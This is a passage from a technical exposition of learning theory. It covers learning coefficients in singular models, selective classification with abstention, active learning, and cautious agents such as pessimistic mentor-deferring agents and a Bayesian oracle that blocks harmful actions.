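So λ = 1/2 and k = 2. For comparison, a regular model with excess risk a² + b² has V(ε) = πε/4 and λ = 1. At ε = 0.0001, the near-optimal share is 5.6% for the singular model and 0.008% for the regular one.

### Why averaging can beat the best-fitting point

Under log loss, ERM is maximum likelihood. The Gibbs distribution with η = m is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, as *Practical calibration of the temperature parameter in Gibbs posteriors* (2020) points out. A Bayesian predicts by averaging the probabilities that the hypotheses assign, weighted by the posterior. Since log loss is convex, the loss of this averaged prediction is never higher than the expected loss of a single hypothesis drawn from the posterior.

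The learning coefficient determines how well the Bayesian does. Suppose the m examples arrive one at a time and the Bayesian predicts each before seeing it. The expected total log loss exceeds that of the true distribution by at most

ln(1/V(ε)) + mε,

for any ε. Setting ε = 1/m makes this about λ·ln m plus a constant, ignoring the multiplicity. If the total grows like λ·ln m, one more example adds λ·ln((m + 1)/m), or about λ/m. Watanabe proved that λ/m is indeed the leading term in the Bayesian's expected excess risk. It is 1/(2m) for the singular model above and 1/m for the regular one, although both have two parameters.

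Maximum likelihood also achieves 1/(2m) in the singular model, because the predictions depend only on the product ab, a single number to estimate. With 10,000 examples, Bayesian prediction does about a fifth better because so much of the prior lies near ab = 0.

The difference can be much larger. Suppose b now selects one of 1,000 unrelated features, each +1 or −1 at random, and the model predicts a times that feature. If y is again pure noise, a = 0 is right and b makes no difference. Maximum likelihood picks the feature that happens to match the noise best, just as ERM picked the luckiest of the thousand guessers, and its expected excess risk is about 5.9/m. But a setting's excess risk is a², which is at most ε for a share √ε of settings, so λ is still 1/2 and the Bayesian's excess risk is about 0.5/m. The posterior spreads its weight over many features, so the best-matching one usually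 has little influence.

### From exact models to trained networks

The theory also predicts which kind of solution the posterior will favour. The *local learning coefficient* measures how the volume shrinks around one particular minimum, and the posterior weight near that minimum is roughly proportional to

e^(−m·L_S)·m^(−λ).

*Patterning* (2026) describes the consequence as a preference for simpler solutions. With 10,000 examples, if two solutions have equal training loss and local coefficients of 10 and 12, the first gets about 100 million times as much weight. It still gets more weight if its training loss is higher by less than 0.0018. This margin shrinks as the sample grows, so the posterior can switch from a simple solution to a more complex and more accurate one.

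Exact coefficients are known only for some models. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) derives them for factor analysis, which explains many observed variables by a few hidden ones. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for three-layer networks and notes that an earlier formula can be far from the known values.

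For large language models, researchers have to estimate the coefficient by sampling around the trained weights. Urdshals and colleagues did this for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the estimates with how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with larger estimated coefficients were generally harder to compress. When they compressed the models by rounding the weights, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This supports using the estimates to measure complexity, but it doesn't test whether they predict error on new data. Nobody knows the true coefficients of models this large.

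The more serious objection is that developers don't train networks by drawing from a Bayesian posterior. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) says that the link with generalisation is proven in the Bayesian setting and unknown outside it, and Levine also treats gradient descent as an open question. The results also describe a fixed model as the amount of data grows without limit, whereas networks often have more parameters than training examples. On small samples, networks trained by gradient descent were considerably more accurate than randomly drawn networks with zero training error, so volume alone can't explain their accuracy there.

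## What is gained and lost by abstaining when good hypotheses disagree?

The learners discussed so far must answer on every input, even where good hypotheses disagree. A learner that may answer "don't know" can pass such cases to someone else, such as a doctor. Freund and colleagues give an example in which the best hypothesis in the class errs on 1% of cases, but the sample is so small that ERM is likely to return one that errs on 5%. The user can learn from a bound that about 5% of the answers may be wrong, but not which ones. Ideally, a learner that can abstain would do so here on about 4% of cases and be wrong on about 1%.

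### Weighing yes against no

Freund and colleagues give every hypothesis the weight e^(−η·L_S(h)), as in a Gibbs distribution with a uniform prior. For a new input x, let W₊(x) be the total weight of the hypotheses that answer yes and W₋(x) the total weight of those that answer no. The learner computes the *log ratio*

(1/η) · ln( W₊(x) / W₋(x) ).

It answers yes if the log ratio is above a threshold t, no if it is below −t, and abstains in between.

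Suppose η = 100 and three hypotheses have training errors of 10%, 11% and 14%. Their weights relative to the first are 1, 0.37 and 0.02. If the first answers yes and the other two answer no, the log of the ratio of yes weight to no weight, divided by η, is about 0.01. If only the third answers no, it is 0.043. With a threshold of 0.038, the learner abstains in the first case and answers yes in the second.

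That threshold comes from the formula

t = 2√( ln(√2/δ) / m ) + η/(8m),

with m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The number of hypotheses doesn't appear in it. As with the Gibbs distribution, replacing one example has little effect: (1/η)·ln W₊ and (1/η)·ln W₋ each change by at most 1/m. A quantity that depends so little on any one of m independent examples stays close to its average. The log ratio from the sample is therefore usually close to the *true log ratio*, which uses true risks in place of training errors. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the learner gives an answer that contradicts the true log ratio on at most a share δ of inputs. This argument needs no union bound over the class.

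When η is large, the log ratio is approximately the lowest training error among hypotheses that answer no, minus the lowest among those that answer yes. The error in this approximation is at most ln|H|/η.

### Few mistakes, at a price in abstentions

For a finite class, Freund and colleagues prove one bound on mistakes and one on abstentions, both as shares of all inputs. Leaving out constants in the terms that shrink with m,

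mistakes ≤ 2L* + ln(m)/m^(1/2 − κ) + δ,

abstentions ≤ 5L* + (√ln(1/δ) + ln|H|)/m^(1/2 − κ),

where the user picks κ between 0 and 1/2. The 2 has the same origin as in the bound for a majority vote. The second bound also requires a minimum sample size, which grows with ln|H|.

The first bound doesn't include the class size because the class size affects the threshold instead. In these bounds η grows with ln|H|, and t grows with η, so a richer class leads to more abstentions rather than more mistakes. Suppose there are 2^1000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the best risk is 1%, and δ = 0.01. ERM's risk bound is then 38%. With κ = 0.1, the abstaining learner makes mistakes on at most 8% of inputs. But its threshold is 0.39, so it answers only if the training error of the best hypothesis on the losing side is roughly 39 percentage points higher than that of the best on the winning side. At this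 sample size, the theorem doesn't limit how often the learner abstains.

With a small class and plenty of data, ERM has the better guarantee. For 1,000 hypotheses and 25 million examples, its risk is at most about 1.1%. If η is small enough for the abstention bound to apply, the abstaining learner's bounds are about 7% for mistakes and 13% for abstentions.

A user can measure the abstention rate on unlabelled inputs instead of relying on a bound on it, because whether the learner abstains doesn't depend on the true label. Unlabelled inputs are usually much easier to get than labelled ones.

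The most extreme case is a class that contains every possible function. For each function that outputs yes on an unseen input, another differs only on that input and has the same training error. The log ratio is therefore zero on every unseen input, and the learner abstains on all of them, whereas ERM would return an arbitrary answer.

At the other extreme, the learner can beat every hypothesis in the class. In an earlier example, one hypothesis had a risk of 1/8 and many others had a risk of 1/4, but three quarters of the others were right on every input. With η = 1, the true log ratio favours the right answer by about ln 3, or 1.1, on every input. By the stability argument, 20 examples are enough to bring the expected error below 1 in 70,000, even with a threshold of zero. With the same number of examples, if there are 10,000 of the weaker hypotheses and they err independently on the sample,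 ERM almost always returns one with a risk of 1/4, because about 32 of them make no training errors.

### Answering only when all agree

A stricter learner abstains whenever one good hypothesis disagrees with the others. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) analyse this rule for the realisable case in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. *Selective classification* is classification with the option to abstain. *Coverage* is the share of inputs the learner answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate on those inputs.

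Their learner answers only when every hypothesis in the version space gives the same answer. The true rule is in the version space, so these answers are always right and the selective risk is zero. No other learner with this guarantee can have higher coverage, because it would have to answer on some input where two consistent hypotheses disagree. Either hypothesis could be the true rule, so its answer could be wrong.

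For a finite class, with probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage is at least

1 − (|H|·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 1,000 rectangles, 10,000 men and δ = 0.05, the stricter learner is guaranteed to classify at least 93% of men. The guarantee falls to 31% with 10,000 rectangles, because the bound on abstentions grows linearly with the size of the class, not logarithmically. With 1,000 rectangles, the stricter learner may have to abstain on up to 7% of men to avoid ERM's errors, which affect at most about 0.1% of men in the realisable case.

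El-Yaniv and Wiener show that some classes do have this drawback. The earlier class, in which each rule labels exactly one town yes, is an example. After 1,000 draws from 1,000 equally likely towns, about 37% of the towns remain unseen. Each of them has one surviving rule that labels it yes, so the strict learner abstains on all of them, although any single surviving rule would be wrong about only one town. The learner of Freund and colleagues, with η = 20, labels every town no and makes no mistakes, because nearly a thousand other rules outweigh the one that labels it yes.

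With infinitely many hypotheses, coverage can be zero at every sample size. Suppose the positive examples lie on one arc, the negative examples on another, and the two arcs bulge towards each other. For any unseen point on an arc, some straight line separates it from the training points on the same arc and still classifies the whole sample correctly. The learner therefore abstains everywhere, even though ordinary ERM becomes very accurate. But El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that coverage for linear classifiers approaches 100% as the sample grows if the inputs come from a mixture of normal distributions.

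### How much do near-optimal hypotheses disagree?

Because no learner can guarantee correct answers in the agnostic setting, El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* instead guarantees agreement with h*, the best hypothesis in the class. The learner takes the near-optimal set with tolerance 2α, where α comes from a VC bound, and answers only where all hypotheses in the set agree. With high probability the set contains h*, in which case every answer matches the one h* would give.

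The learner abstains on the *disagreement region*, the inputs on which at least two of the kept hypotheses differ. We can bound its size by considering all the hypotheses that differ from h* on at most a share r of inputs, and finding the share of inputs on which at least one of them differs from h*. The *disagreement coefficient* θ is the largest ratio of that share to r, over all r above some minimum.

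Suppose each hypothesis is a cutoff between 0 and 1, and inputs are spread evenly over that range. Cutoffs that differ from h* on at most 1% of inputs lie within 0.01 of it on either side. Together they differ from it on 2% of inputs, so θ = 2. In the town example, each rule differs from the true one on only one town in 1,000, but together they differ from it on all 1,000. This makes θ = 1,000, which is why the strict learner abstained so often.

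The first coverage guarantee for the agnostic setting needed an extra condition on the noise. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, removed it by using a tolerance that shrinks when the training error is low. With probability at least 1 − δ, their learner abstains on at most a share

θ · ( 2L* + 11A/m + 6√(A·L*/m) )

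of inputs, where A = 4d·ln(16em/(dδ)) and d is the VC dimension. For cutoffs with L* = 1% and δ = 0.05, this is 28% with 10,000 examples and 5.3% with a million. It never falls below 4%.

The 2L* in this bound comes from the earlier limit on how often two classifiers can disagree, and more data can't always remove it. Suppose the right answer is always no, one rule wrongly answers yes on the lowest 1% of inputs, and the only other rule does so on the highest 1%. The two rules tie for best, so a learner that must match both whenever it answers has to abstain on 2% of inputs, however much data it has.

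Checking whether all near-optimal hypotheses agree on an input requires solving one more ERM problem, restricted to hypotheses that disagree with the minimiser on that input. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the resulting increase in training error the *disbelief index*. A large index means that hypotheses giving the opposite answer fit the training data much worse. At large η, the index approximately equals the magnitude of Freund and colleagues' log ratio, so the two methods are more similar than they appear.

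El-Yaniv and Wiener tested an approximate version with linear classifiers on six medical datasets, using 100 training examples each time. The usual method is to abstain on the inputs nearest the boundary. Abstaining on those with the lowest disbelief index gave fewer errors at the same coverage on five datasets, with no clear difference on the sixth. On the Pima dataset, the usual method's error rate never fell below 8%, however often it abstained, whereas abstaining by the index reduced it to zero. Using the index took much longer because classifiers have to be fitted separately for each test input.

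### Asking instead of abstaining

In *active learning*, a learner sees unlabelled inputs and chooses which labels to request. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's active learner requests a label only if the near-optimal hypotheses disagree on the input. In the realisable case, with evenly spread inputs and a true cutoff of 0.5, such a learner needs only about 18 labels for 10,000 inputs, because the region of disagreement around the cutoff keeps shrinking. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv prove that, up to logarithmic factors, abstaining rarely and requesting few labels are each equivalent to having a small disagreement coefficient.

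Asking is harder when a learner acts, because its actions affect the situations it faces next, so the examples are no longer independent. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents a learner for this case that imitates a human demonstrator. It starts with a prior over models of the demonstrator, which it updates after each demonstration. It ranks the models by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the combined probability of that model and those ranked above it. The learner's probability of taking any given action is the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

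For example, suppose one kept model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 50% each. The imitator takes the first action with probability 50% and the second with probability 30%. It asks the other 20% of the time, but would never ask if the models agreed.

As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator itself is never more likely to take a given action than the demonstrator would be. Even counting the actions the demonstrator takes when it steps in, no action is ever more than twice as likely at any step as it would be under the demonstrator alone, and actions the demonstrator would never take remain impossible. The probability that the true model is ever dropped is at most c/w, where w is its prior probability.

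Cohen and colleagues tried this on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. With 531,441 possible models and c set to 10^(−14), the probability of dropping the true model was at most about five in a billion. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. The theorem guarantees far less than this. It bounds the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, and in this example the bound is about 2 × 10^50. This implies that questions eventually become rare but gives no useful estimate of when.

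The guarantees also assume that the class contains the true model of the demonstrator, an assumption that Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many realistic settings. Choosing c is also difficult, because it must be well below w, and nobody knows w in advance.

### Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that doesn't aim only to match its mentor, as an imitator would, but can do better while still avoiding unfamiliar risks. The agent keeps just enough of its most probable world models for their combined probability to exceed a threshold β, such as 95%. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward under any of these models and follows the plan with the highest score. This makes the agent reluctant to explore, so it sometimes lets the mentor act, mainly when the mentor might plausibly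 earn much more reward than the agent would.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety result is that, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if nobody has told it which events are bad.

The proof uses a model that matches the true world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Before the event, this model and the true one fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the pessimistic model, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

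The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/p, where p is the gloomy model's prior probability. If p is one in a million, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. The agent must then plan for the worst among nearly all the models it can conceive of, and Cohen and Hutter describe the general version as intractable. The result applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the same pessimism can stop the agent from being the first to do something useful. The results about reward hold only in the long run, and all the results require the true world to be in the model class.

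Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use similar caution to decide whether to block a single action by an AI system. They compare hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. A vote may go wrong if that member is in the minority. Following the member who predicts the most harm is safe, but it gives implausible theories a veto. They compromise by choosing the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, then using that theory's harm estimate.

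Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict that an action causes harm with probability 1%, 50% and 100% respectively. The weighted average is 6.4%, so a system with a 10% limit would allow the action. The cautious estimate instead uses the harm probability from the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. That is the second theory, with a product of 0.045, so the estimate is 50% and the system blocks the action.

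With independent data, this estimate is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, any theory with a larger product than the true theory's must assign harm a higher probability. But the theorem gives no limit on how much data this takes. In the example, 50% is too low if the third theory is true. The true theory also needs a nonzero prior, and someone has to supply data with information about what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues also give bounds for dependent data, but these bounds hold only with some probability and generally get looser as that probability is raised.

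### When agreement is misleading

Good hypotheses can share errors, as the 50 medical networks did. Where the near-optimal set is unanimous, the strict learner gives the same answer as h*, even when h* is wrong. Freund and colleagues' learner can be wrong with less agreement, since a split of 55% to 45% is enough for it to answer when η = 5 and there are 10,000 examples. The earlier construction that doubles the error of a majority vote can therefore work against this learner too, which is why the factor of 2 in its mistake bound is necessary.

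If the class has no good hypothesis, the strict learner abstains only when the bad ones it keeps disagree. With the thousand guessers and 100 examples, the guaranteed tolerance keeps the whole class, and the learner almost always abstains, as it should. But if the class contains only "always yes", there can be no disagreement, so the learner never abstains, however often that hypothesis is wrong. The cautious harm estimate has a similar weakness. If the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it, which may all underestimate the harm.

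When the inputs change but the true rule doesn't, agreement can still be reliable. In the realisable case, the strict learner's answers remain correct for any mix of inputs, because the true rule is still in the version space, though the learner may abstain much more often. In the earlier example of two features that stop matching at a new hospital, a learner whose near-optimal set contains a classifier for each feature abstains on exactly the 20% of cases where the features differ. A learner that uses a pool of trained networks won't abstain on those cases if the networks all rely on the same feature. If the relation between inputs and labels changes, all the hypotheses may agree on an answer that is out of date.

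The log ratio doesn't measure label noise, which is a different kind of uncertainty. Freund and colleagues consider 100 rules, one with a risk of 10% and the others with risks above 20%. With 10,000 examples and η = 200, the log ratio favours the best rule's answer by at least about 0.077, even where all 99 others disagree. This is above the threshold of 0.039, so the learner practically never abstains and is wrong 10% of the time. It has identified the best rule, but the labels in some cases may still be close to random. To abstain on those cases, a user needs an estimate of each label's probability. Freund and colleagues note that the log ratio would need calibrating against actual outcomes before it could provide one.
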